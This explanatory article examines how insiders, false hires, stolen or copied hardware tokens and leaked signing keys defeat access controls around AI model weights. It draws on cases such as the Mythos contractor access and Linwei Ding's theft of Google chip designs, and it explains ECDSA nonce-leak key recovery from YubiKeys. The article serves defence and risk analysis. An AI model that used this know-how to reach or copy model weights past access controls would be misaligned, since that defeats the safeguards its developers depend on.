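# How insiders, stolen hardware tokens, coercion and leaked signing keys defeat access controls on AI systems

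## What AI access controls protect and how they check people

Access control in computer security determines who may use a system and what each person may do there. It matters to AI developers because a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file that can be copied. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on other hardware, without the developer's involvement or usage rules. To prevent this, developers rely on their staff, the devices staff use to log in, and cryptographic keys, all of which attackers have ways to compromise.

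### What there is to protect

Copies of the weights matter most, because nobody can take a copy back. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, a model still in development, to approved outside researchers with too few restrictions on the files, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, classifies the leak as accidental exposure.

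Using a restricted model gives an intruder less than having a copy of it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model for about 40 chosen companies. A handful of people in a private Discord chat began using it the same day, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg. They could only send the model prompts and read its answers. Such an intruder depends on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off the access if it knows about it. The Discord group still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later.

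Developers also have to protect the systems that train and run models, because someone who can write to those systems can do harm without stealing anything. Hurel and colleagues distinguish between reading a model's internals and changing them. Changes such as poisoned training data or an edited safety control affect everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get round a model's safety training) works for one session.

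The last asset is the right to publish software as the developer. On 31 March 2026 an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular programming library. The job had access to OpenAI's code-signing certificate, the credential that shows a Mac that an app really comes from OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that a thief who had the certificate could sign other code and pass it off as OpenAI's. The first victims would be ordinary people installing what looked like ChatGPT. OpenAI judged from the timing of the job that the theft had probably failed, but replaced the certificate anyway. Six weeks later it was replacing certificates again, because malware on two employees' devices had reached code repositories that held signing certificates for several platforms, according to OpenAI's *Our response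 to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI found no malicious software bearing its signature in either case.

Developers guard these assets separately, at least in part. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral, working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme (a scheme that invites outsiders to report flaws), used AI agents to probe the company and found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in third-party business software. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Washington Post, says the researchers reached meeting notes, pay details and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach model weights or the code of its AI systems, and that they had first spent several days trying and failing to break Anthropic's own software. The two companies dispute how serious the finding was.

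According to Anthropic, the barrier between the office systems and the weights held. But information gets past such barriers more easily than people do. The Mythos group reportedly worked out where the model was located from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had earlier stolen from the AI training start-up Mercor. Slack conversations about advanced models could help attackers in the same way.

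### Claims, proofs and permissions

Identification is claiming an identity, for example by typing a username. Authentication tests that claim, and authorisation determines what the person may then do. Authentication and authorisation are easy to confuse, but they can fail separately. If a contractor logs in correctly and opens a file that contractors were not meant to see, the fault lies in authorisation, and a better login device would not have helped.

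Authentication relies on credentials, which are anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. These fall into three kinds, called factors: something the person knows, such as a password; something the person has, such as a phone or a hardware token; and something about the person's body, such as a fingerprint. A hardware token is a physical device that uses a secret stored inside it to prove its holder's identity. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two different factors, so a password plus a PIN does not count because both are things the person knows.

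*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard for logins to its own online services, accepts a fingerprint or face only in combination with a physical device. One reason is that neither is secret, since people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch and a camera can capture a face. Another is that matching a fingerprint or face is a matter of probability, whereas a password is either right or wrong. The standard allows up to one false match in 10,000 attempts by impostors who do not try to fake a fingerprint or face, and recommends that systems reject the right person less than 5% of the time.

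Hardware tokens use public-key signatures. The token holds a private key, which is a large secret number, and the developer's server holds the matching public key, which need not be secret. The token can sign any piece of data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the data since. Calculating the private key from the public key would take far more computing power than any attacker has.

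A login uses this in an exchange called challenge-response. The server sends the token a random number that it has not used before, the token signs it, and the server checks the signature. The standard specifies at least 64 random bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values. An eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot reuse it to log in, because the next login will use a different number. A recorded password can be reused because it is the same every time. The server also stores only public keys, so a thief who copies the whole list still cannot log in as anybody.

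When OpenAI code-signs an app, it uses the same mathematics that a hardware token uses to sign a random number. In both cases, a valid signature shows which key signed the data, but not who controlled the key at the time.

### One request for the weights

Developers do not publish every step an employee takes to get access to model weights. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a generic developer's controls from public documents and filled the gaps with assumptions. These controls include hardware security keys, access that needs more than one person, separate network zones, limits on outgoing bandwidth and central monitoring. A researcher who needs the weights for an experiment would plausibly go through such controls as follows.

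It begins months earlier, with enrolment. The developer checks her identity, opens an account and registers a token to it by storing the token's public key beside her name. Every later check relies on that record. If an impostor registered a different token under her name, that token's signatures would be mathematically valid even though the impostor was making them.

To log in on the day, she enters her username and unlocks the token with a PIN or a fingerprint, and the token answers the server's challenge. The server then opens a session and issues a session token, a piece of data that lets her browser make further requests without her logging in each time. At the strictest of the three levels that Temoshok and colleagues define, she must authenticate again after at most 12 hours, and they recommend ending the session after 15 minutes of inactivity. AI companies can adopt these limits but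 are not obliged to.

Her request for the weights next goes through the permission check. Software compares the request with a policy that covers whether she is on the project, whether her machine is approved, and whether a colleague has to agree. The check can be no better than the policy. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents describe the mechanisms that enforce access rules in some detail, but do not identify who writes the rules. Each company may well have such a person, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does, or whether anyone notices when many small exceptions add up to a large one.

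If the developer encrypts its stored weights, someone with permission to read the file also needs a decryption key to use it. Managing such keys is a typical use of a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them without releasing them. The HSM keeps a master key inside and uses it to unlock a second key, specific to that file, which goes to the machine that will run the model. The weights are then unencrypted in that machine's memory, so protecting them depends on controlling where they can be sent. Because weights are very large files, limited outbound bandwidth makes copying them slow and conspicuous.

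Finally, the system logs her account, the device, the time and the file. Someone will have to infer later whether she was the one at the keyboard.

Privileged access management is the practice of granting, limiting, recording and withdrawing powerful access rights, and it covers much of this route. Done well, it would give the researcher access to this one file for the length of the experiment and then remove that access automatically. Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts its purpose as a separate risk.

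In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security work. Access control and the management of weight keys both scored as highly important but unlikely to progress much with $10 million over two years. The evidence is thin because the survey gathered only 546 ratings across 105 areas, or about five per area.

### What a successful login proves

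When every step works, multi-factor authentication proves that, at one moment, somebody controlled the registered token and could unlock it. This stops a thief who has only the PIN or only the token. Temoshok and colleagues promise no more than proof of control. Even their strictest level offers "very high confidence that the claimant controls authenticators", which is a claim about devices and secrets.

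The standard does have a requirement called authentication intent, under which a person must respond explicitly to each login request, for instance by pressing a button on the token. This is meant to stop malware from using a plugged-in token without the owner's knowledge. The button press shows that the login was deliberate, but not why the person logged in or whether they did so willingly. A researcher who plans to sell the weights will press the button, and so will one who is acting because somebody has threatened her family.

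The login also doesn't show who acts afterwards. For the rest of the session the server relies on the session token, so anyone who obtains that token, or sits down at the unlocked laptop, inherits the user's access. When a user lets an application act on their behalf, the application receives an access token that can stay valid long after the user has left, and the standard forbids services to treat that token, on its own, as a sign that the user is present. Asking for proof more often would help up to a point, but Temoshok and colleagues warn that constant prompts lead people to use workarounds, such as having the computer remember the PIN, which make the prompts weaker evidence of who is there.

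### Four ways to fail with sound cryptography

The controls can therefore fail even when every signature is valid. An authorized person may misuse their access, as when the researcher copies the weights for a rival. Someone else may hold that person's device, or data that works in its place. In August 2025, as Hurel and colleagues recount, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to pull large volumes of customer data out of Salesforce. A threat or a court order may force an authorized person to act. A key may also be used to sign something false, such as an app that carries a developer's signature but came from someone else.

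Failures are sorted this way because they need different repairs. Revocation means declaring a credential or key invalid so that systems stop accepting it. It quickly stops a stolen token from working once somebody reports the theft, but it does nothing about a dishonest researcher whom nobody suspects. Coercion calls for arrangements that require more than one person's agreement. A leaked signing key has to be replaced everywhere people trusted it, which takes time. OpenAI gave its Mac users about 30 days to update in each of its two cases, because revoking the old certificate at once could have blocked its own genuine apps.

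A single case can fit more than one category. Suppose an employee's badge doubles as a login card, and the employee lends it, with the PIN, to a friend who is curious about an unreleased model. In the login itself, the wrong person is using the right device, and the card's key falsely identifies the friend as the employee. For the employer, the loan is misconduct by a trusted member of staff. If the friend had threatened the employee, it would be coercion. It is most useful to classify the case by whose decision let the friend in. An insider is a person with authorised access, including a contractor or supplier, who misuses it or lets others use it, so an employee who willingly lends the card is an insider, whatever the server recorded.

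Temoshok and colleagues state that their protections are meant to guard against theft and do not cover people who share credentials on purpose, and that "very few technical controls" can detect or prevent such sharing. Replacing the PIN with a fingerprint would require the employee to be present at login, but the employee could still touch the sensor and then hand the laptop to someone else.

The Mythos leak may have happened in a similar way. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. If that person shared them willingly, the login check worked as designed and outsiders still used the model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. He said that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access,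 and that each added company made the model more likely to reach someone who should not have it.

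## Insiders: people who misuse access they were given

The contractor whose login reportedly gave a Discord group access to Mythos seems to have been curious about new models. Other insiders want money or a head start for their own company, and some don't realise they are doing anything wrong. An employer or client gave them all access, so a login check lets them through.

### Four kinds of insider

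A malicious insider misuses access on their own initiative, for profit, revenge or a cause. A recruited insider does so because an outside party offered them something, such as a bribe or a job. A careless insider intends no harm but makes it easier for someone else to misuse access, for instance by lending a login. An impersonated insider is an impostor whom the employer has hired, or given credentials, under a false name. Employees who act under threat are a separate problem, because they would refuse if they safely could.

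When an outsider steals a password or token, its owner will usually report the loss on noticing it, but a malicious or recruited insider is the credential's owner and will not report anything. Whoever pays a recruited insider is also an outsider, but depends on the employee's knowing cooperation.

Carelessness is harder to distinguish from theft. An employee who types a password into a convincing fake login page has had it stolen, while one who texts it to a friend has chosen to share it, even if the friend does something with it that the employee never imagined. Leaving a password on a note beside the monitor falls somewhere between the two.

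An insider hired under a false identity may have stolen that identity from someone else, but does not steal the laptop, account or token used to get in. The employer issued them, so there is no rightful owner to report them missing.

### Why stronger login checks do not stop insiders

The argument runs as follows:

1. A login check tests whether a person controls a credential registered to an account.
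2. An insider controls such a credential, because the employer issued it.
3. A stricter check, such as one that adds a fingerprint to the PIN, is harder to pass only for people who do not control the credential.
4. The insider does the harm through actions that the account has permission to take.

If all four are true, an insider passes the check however strict it is, and can then do the harm.

The first and third premises are close to definitions. The second is true of malicious and recruited insiders who use their own accounts, but it is less certain for the rest. A hardware token does not release its secret, so a careless employee could not text it to a friend and would have to hand over the token itself. An impostor controls a valid token only because an earlier identity check failed, and a better check at enrolment might have kept them out. The fourth premise fails when an insider wants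 something their own account cannot reach, because they then need a colleague's login, as an outsider would.

Strong logins help against insiders who try to use a colleague's wider permissions. If each engineer's account opens only with that engineer's token, a dishonest engineer cannot easily log in as a colleague.

They also help investigators work out who did something. A log entry identifies an account, which comes close to identifying a person if only one person can open that account. If twelve people know an administrator's password, the entry only narrows the search to those twelve. Hardware tokens make accounts awkward to share, which pushes companies towards individual accounts. The risk of being identified may also deter some people. But somebody has to read the log first, and at Google that took more than a year and a half.

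### The engineer who copied Google's chip designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began taking files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023 (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*). The pages described Google's custom AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

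According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding copied the contents of Google's files into new documents on his work laptop and uploaded those instead of the originals, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A stricter login would not have stopped him, because he was using his own account and work laptop. Limits on outgoing bandwidth would not have stopped him either, since two thousand pages take up very little space compared with a model's weights.

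Meanwhile, around June 2022, he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of the Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own AI company and acting as its chief executive. The US Department of Justice says he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs.

According to the indictment, Google noticed him uploading more files in December 2023 while he was in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He did not mention his earlier uploads, and less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded those files to his own computer. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched the records of his network activity,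 which had been available all along.

Google also checked its security footage and found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the door of his building on several days that December, which made it look as though Ding was at work in the United States. The badge was genuine and the reader worked correctly. As with the lent login card in the earlier example, the system recorded only that a card was present, and people assumed its owner was too. The scans served only to create a false record, not to let an outsider in. The indictment charged only Ding.

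On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, leaving only the trade-secret counts for sentencing. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found the evidence for this insufficient. The ruling described the theft shown at trial as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The Justice Department's January announcement of a first conviction for AI-related economic espionage is therefore out of date.

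Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

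The judge's description is worrying for security teams. If a feeble and disorganised theft could go unnoticed for that long at Google, which has far more security staff than most AI developers, a careful one might never have been discovered.

### The contractor and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It offered the model for defensive security work to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Nearly all the public information about how the Discord group gained access comes from one article, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen.

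That person appears to have been the contractor. In the article extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the source describes the group using "access the person had as a worker at a third-party contractor". The person had obtained permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company for which they had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. Bloomberg withheld the company's name.

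The permission presumably did not extend to Mythos, because the group had to work out where the model was. It guessed the online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models, which the Mercor breach had exposed. A guessed address should not be enough to gain access, since the server still has to check permissions. If the source's account is right, the contractor's existing access worked on a model the contractor was never meant to use, which would be a failure of authorisation on top of the sharing. The Next Web blames the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor. Both explanations could be true, as it is not publicly known whose software checked permissions.

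Reports differ on whose credentials the group used. SiliconANGLE describes a single forum member's login. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that unauthorised users exploited vendors' shared accounts and API keys, and attributes this to Bloomberg. This claim is weakly supported, since it does not appear in the Slashdot extract, SiliconANGLE or The Next Web. If it is true, it would have been harder for Anthropic to establish who was behind each request.

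The start date is also in dispute. The group told Bloomberg that it got in on 7 April, according to Tech Brew's *random discord group got anthropic mythos before cisa* (2026), while eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) puts the access "just days after" the release. The 7 April date is better supported because Bloomberg had spoken to a participant, while eWeek was summarising other outlets' reports. The access lasted at least until Bloomberg published on 21 April, but the end date is not public.

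Anthropic confirmed much less than the source claimed. It had not confirmed how broad the access was or how long it lasted, according to The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System*.

| Point | Bloomberg's source | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 April, the day of the announcement | Not confirmed |
| Duration | Regular use, still going on 21 April | Not confirmed |
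| Route | A contractor's access and a guessed address | Investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment |
| Other unreleased models | The group could use many of them | Not confirmed |
| Anthropic's own systems | No claim of harm | No evidence of any effect |

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that it could use Mythos on the day of the demonstration, but much weaker evidence of when its access began or what else it could reach. Anthropic's statement is also limited because the company made it while it was still investigating.

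The source said that the group meant no harm. It built simple websites with Mythos and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice. Monitoring only for dangerous requests would have missed this use. Avoiding those prompts suggests that the group knew Anthropic would object, as does the source's request for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The contractor therefore probably broke the rules deliberately rather than carelessly, though possibly without wishing to hurt anyone.

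### What xAI alleges

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has accused a former engineer of taking its secrets. Its complaint of August 2025 alleges that Xuechen Li, who had worked on the Grok model, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These are one side's claims in a civil suit.

xAI sued OpenAI separately the following month, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff in order to get at its secrets. A federal judge dismissed that case in February 2026, finding that the complaint described what former employees had done and said little about the conduct of OpenAI itself. A further dismissal followed in June. Neither ruling decides whether Li took anything.

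If xAI's account is accurate, Li copied the files when he was about to change jobs, which is when many employers watch their staff most closely. But Ding began uploading about 19 months before he resigned, so monitoring that began with his notice would have caught only the end of the theft.

### Recruitment and false hires

It is debatable whether anybody recruited Ding. A company was courting him when he started copying, but the Justice Department's account of the trial mentions no request for Google's files. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. The jury heard that the Chinese government set up such plans to attract people who could contribute to the country's economic and technological growth. In his application, he wrote about helping China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. But he was the one who applied, and the judge found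 too little evidence that he meant to benefit the state.

Clearer examples come from outside AI development. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, the FBI arrested Kriuchkov, and he later pleaded guilty. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support agents to copy customer records they could already see as part of their work. The criminals then demanded $20 million to keep quiet, and Coinbase refused.

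An employee protected Tesla by reporting Kriuchkov's offer, which no login system could have done. If the employee had turned the money down and kept silent, Tesla might never have heard of the plan. AI developers have at least as much reason to worry about bribery, because training a leading model costs many times what Kriuchkov offered.

An outsider can gain an insider's access without finding an employee willing to cooperate, by getting hired under a false identity. In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 described how it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who was actually a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a doctored photograph. He passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. The laptop KnowBe4 sent him began loading malware almost as soon as he received it, and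 the company noticed and cut the machine off. It said that he got no access to its data.

Such hires can involve a helper in the employer's country. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The employers mailed laptops to addresses they believed were their new employees' homes. Chapman kept many of the laptops running in her house while the real workers controlled them from abroad. The employers saw the right account logging in from a company laptop at an American address.

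The workers in Chapman's scheme mostly wanted salaries, which came to about $17 million. That probably made them harder to notice than KnowBe4's recruit, because an employer has little reason to investigate someone who does the job. The same person could still copy files later. A stronger login would not have exposed the workers, since the employers had registered impostors as employees. Checking each new hire's identity in person before issuing the first credential would have been more likely to expose them.

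### Why there is no confirmed case of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. Nobody is known to have copied weights in the Mythos leak or Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic either.

A count of thefts that includes only people breaking in and taking weights would leave out two leaks of models whose developers had shared the files. The LLaMA files reached BitTorrent after Meta had sent them to approved researchers. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He described the employee as over-enthusiastic. Mistral had given the customer the files, so the employee was an insider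 in the sense used here.

The absence of public cases is also weak evidence that no thefts have happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the developer cannot see him running the copy. A theft enters the public record only if the developer detects it and somebody then discloses and confirms it. Developers may keep quiet for commercial reasons or because investigators ask them to.

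Suppose that each theft has the same chance, *d*, of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that *n* thefts all stay hidden is then (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 50%, five thefts would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so an empty public record would be fairly good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If *d* is 10%, five thefts would all stay hidden about 59% of the time. Nobody knows the real value of *d*, but it is probably lower for a government that wants to use a model quietly than for a hobbyist who wants to show it off.

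The known cases suggest that discovery depends largely on luck. Google reviewed Ding's records after he had promoted his start-up in public, and the Mythos story broke because a participant talked to a reporter. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, China already had. The worry is reasonable, since intelligence services can use a route that is open to hobbyists, but he offered no evidence that any had done so. Using Mythos through Anthropic's servers also would not have given China the weights.

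Even thefts that become public take time to do so. Ding began copying in May 2022, and the public learned of it from the indictment in March 2024, 22 months later. If a weight theft took as long to become public, a record ending in December 2025 would not include any that began after about February 2024.

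## Stolen and copied hardware tokens

An outsider who cannot bribe an employee or get hired must obtain someone's credentials another way. Hardware tokens are among the hardest credentials to obtain because the secret stays inside a device that its owner usually carries. A thief can still take the token, and researchers have shown that someone who borrows certain tokens can extract the secret and make a working copy.

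### How a FIDO token logs its owner in

Most modern tokens follow standards from the FIDO (Fast Identity Online) Alliance, an industry group. Yubico's YubiKeys are the most widespread. Logins under the current standard, FIDO2, use challenge-response, but the token has a separate key pair for each website, and its response depends on which website sent the challenge.

Yadav and Seamons (2024), in *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, describe the steps. Registration happens once for each account:

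1. The website sends the browser a challenge and the details of the account.
2. The browser passes these to the token, together with the website's address.
3. The owner touches the token to agree, and the token creates a new key pair for that address.
4. The token keeps the private key and sends back the public key, which the website stores with the account.

A login is similar:

1. The website sends a fresh challenge.
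2. The browser passes it to the token, along with the address of the page that is asking.
3. The token looks for a key pair that belongs to that address.
4. The owner touches the token. If the website demands it, the owner also enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint, and the token checks this itself.
5. The token signs a message that covers the challenge and the address, and the website checks the signature with the stored public key.

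Anyone can touch the token, so the touch shows only that a person is present. The PIN or fingerprint is the only evidence of who that person is. The website never receives either one, so it has to rely on the token's signed statement that the check was made.

Suppose an engineer follows an emailed link to a convincing copy of her company's login page, at an address one letter different from the real one. She types her password, and the attacker immediately enters it on the real page. If her second factor were a six-digit code, she would type that too, and the attacker could log in. With a FIDO token, the real server sends a challenge, which the attacker forwards to her browser. The attack fails because the browser gives the token the fake page's address, and the token has no key pair for that address. Even if she is completely fooled and touches the token repeatedly, it won't produce a signature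 that the real server would accept.

This protection relies on the browser to report the address correctly. A malicious browser extension can interfere with the exchange, and some attacks on accounts do not involve the token.

### What a thief can do with and without the PIN

The owner of a stolen token can report it missing, and the employer then revokes it by deleting its public key from the account. If someone copies the token instead, the owner still has the working original and so has nothing to report. Whoever has the copy can keep logging in until someone replaces the key pair, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

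Before the owner reports a stolen token, its value to the thief depends on what else the login requires.

| Login requires | Thief has the token but no PIN | Thief has the token and PIN |
|---|---|---|
| Password and touch | Gets in only with the password | Gets in only with the password |
| Username and touch | Gets in with the username | Gets in with the username |
| Username, touch and PIN | Cannot get in | Gets in with the username |

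The second arrangement is the weakest, since a colleague's username is rarely a secret. Many companies like the third because it needs no password, but its security depends heavily on the PIN. An attacker is unlikely to guess the PIN, because a token locks itself after a few wrong attempts, but would have a much better chance of learning it by watching the owner type it in a café.

How quickly the owner notices a missing token also matters. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) suggests that employers shorten login sessions so that staff need their tokens more often and miss them sooner. It also recommends having a backup token. This is sensible because people lose things, but the backup probably sits in a drawer, where a thief could take it and the owner might not notice for months.

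### How one leaked number reveals the private key

A token never releases its private key, so a would-be copier has to work the key out from what the token does. To see how that is possible, it helps to look at the formula behind the signatures. FIDO tokens normally use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, or ECDSA, which calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here *d* is the private key and *h* is a number calculated from the message. For each signature, the token picks a new random number *k*, uses it once and throws it away. The token uses *k* to calculate a point on the elliptic curve, and *r* is one coordinate of that point. The number *n* is fixed and public, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The number k⁻¹ is the one that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k* and divided by *n*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*.

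Someone who requests a signature knows *h*, *r*, *s* and *n*, but not *d* or *k*, so they have one equation with two unknowns. Collecting more signatures does not help by itself, because each new equation comes with a new unknown *k*.

If *k* leaks, only *d* is left. Multiplying both sides by *k* gives s·k = h + r·d. Subtracting *h* and then multiplying by r⁻¹ gives

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

Small numbers are enough to check this. Let n = 23, d = 7, k = 5 and h = 12, and let r = 9. (The 9 is a stand-in, as no curve is involved here.) Since 5 × 14 = 70, which is three 23s and 1 left over, k⁻¹ is 14. The token calculates

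s = 14 × (12 + 9 × 7) = 14 × 75 = 1,050, which leaves 15 when divided by 23.

An attacker who sees that s = 15 and has learned that k = 5 first calculates 15 × 5 − 12 = 63. Since 9 × 18 = 162, which is seven 23s and 1 left over, r⁻¹ is 18. Then

d = 18 × 63 = 1,134, which leaves 7 when divided by 23.

That is the private key. With *n* this small, the attacker could have tried all 22 possible keys. FIDO's standard curve has an *n* of 78 digits, which makes trying every key infeasible, but calculating the key from a known *k* is still easy.

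A partial leak of *k* can also be enough, because established methods can find *d* from a few binary digits of *k* for each of many signatures.

### Copying a Titan key and a YubiKey

A chip leaks information about its calculations through side channels, such as the time they take, the power it draws and the electromagnetic signals it emits. In 2021 Victor Lomné and Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, used electromagnetic signals to recover a private key from a Google Titan Security Key. The signals revealed only part of each *k*, the secret random number used to make a signature, so they needed 6,000 observations, according to *A Side Journey to Titan* (2021). Collecting them took about ten hours with the token. The analysis took another six hours, but an attacker could return the token before starting it. Yadav and Seamons put the cost of the equipment at $12,000.

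Three years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that a few minutes of measurement were enough to recover a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci. The YubiKey keeps its keys in a secure element, a small chip built to protect secrets even from someone holding it. The German company Infineon makes the chip and wrote the cryptographic software on it.

Nobody can choose or read the private keys on a FIDO token, so Roche could not test his theories directly on a YubiKey. He bought a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, loaded it with keys he already knew, and studied its signals until he could recover the keys from them. He validated the attack on the card in March 2024 and repeated it on the YubiKey two weeks later.

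The flaw was in the step that calculates k⁻¹. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which performs a series of divisions. The time the divisions took depended on the numbers involved, and the chip's electromagnetic signals revealed that timing. Infineon tried to prevent this by first multiplying *k* by a random number, so that the chip worked on a disguised value. But the random number was only 32 bits long, so it had about four billion possible values, few enough for a computer to search.

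Roche estimates the equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he is confident the cheaper one would have worked. The analysis then took about 24 hours, and he thinks more engineering could bring it below one hour.

These figures would not deter an intelligence service or a well-funded rival, but the attack is harder to carry out secretly than they suggest. The few minutes cover only the recording of signals, not opening the token. Roche opened two new YubiKeys by cutting the plastic, which took a few minutes for one and a few seconds for the other. An attacker would have to put the token in a new case before returning it, or the owner would see the damage. Roche did not study how to do that, so he showed that someone who has the token can copy its keys, but not that the owner would fail to notice.

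The separate key pair for each website also limits this attack, because the attacker has to repeat the measurements and analysis for every account, though they have to open the token only once.

A PIN can block the copying, but only if the attacker does not know it. When a website's key pair requires a PIN for every signature, an attacker without the PIN cannot make the token sign, and so has no signing operation to measure. Yubico confirms that such accounts need the PIN or fingerprint as well as the token. The PIN offers no protection once the attacker has the private key, because only the token checks the PIN, and anyone with the key can sign a statement that the check took place.

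The British security company NCC Group later gave its staff two weeks to reproduce the attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that they made their own measuring equipment and captured the signals Roche had described, but ran out of time before recovering any key. In the company's web announcement, Kondziela calls this a successful replication, which overstates the result. The work does show that other specialists can take the measurements quickly and without the commercial probes. The analysis is still harder, although anyone who attempts it now can start from a published account of a project that took Roche two years, with long breaks.

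### Fourteen years of certificates

The flaw was in a shared component, so it affected many products. Yubico lists the YubiKey 5 Series and Security Key Series with firmware older than 5.7, and the YubiKey Bio with firmware older than 5.7.2, as affected. Another manufacturer's token, the iShield Key 1, was vulnerable before firmware 3.35.0, according to Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01*. NinjaLab says the flaw also affects every existing version of Infineon's trusted platform modules, chips that help a computer check its own software as it starts. A company that bought its main and backup tokens from different brands might have had the same flaw in both.

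The list also includes the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module, if its firmware is older than 2.4.0. To copy a signing key from one, an attacker would need the device and a credential that allows signing. Someone with both could already sign anything, but a copied key would keep working after the employer took back the device and withdrew the permission, which might appeal to an employee about to leave.

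By Roche's count, Infineon chips with the vulnerable software passed about 80 evaluations over 14 years under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories test security products. The evaluations were at the highest or second-highest level of resistance to attack, and none led to a fix. Part of the reason may be that specialists thought the method was safe. Roche quotes an earlier paper that described it as safe because nobody had published a side-channel attack on it. If the evaluators shared that assumption, their 80 evaluations provide much less assurance than 80 independent ones would.

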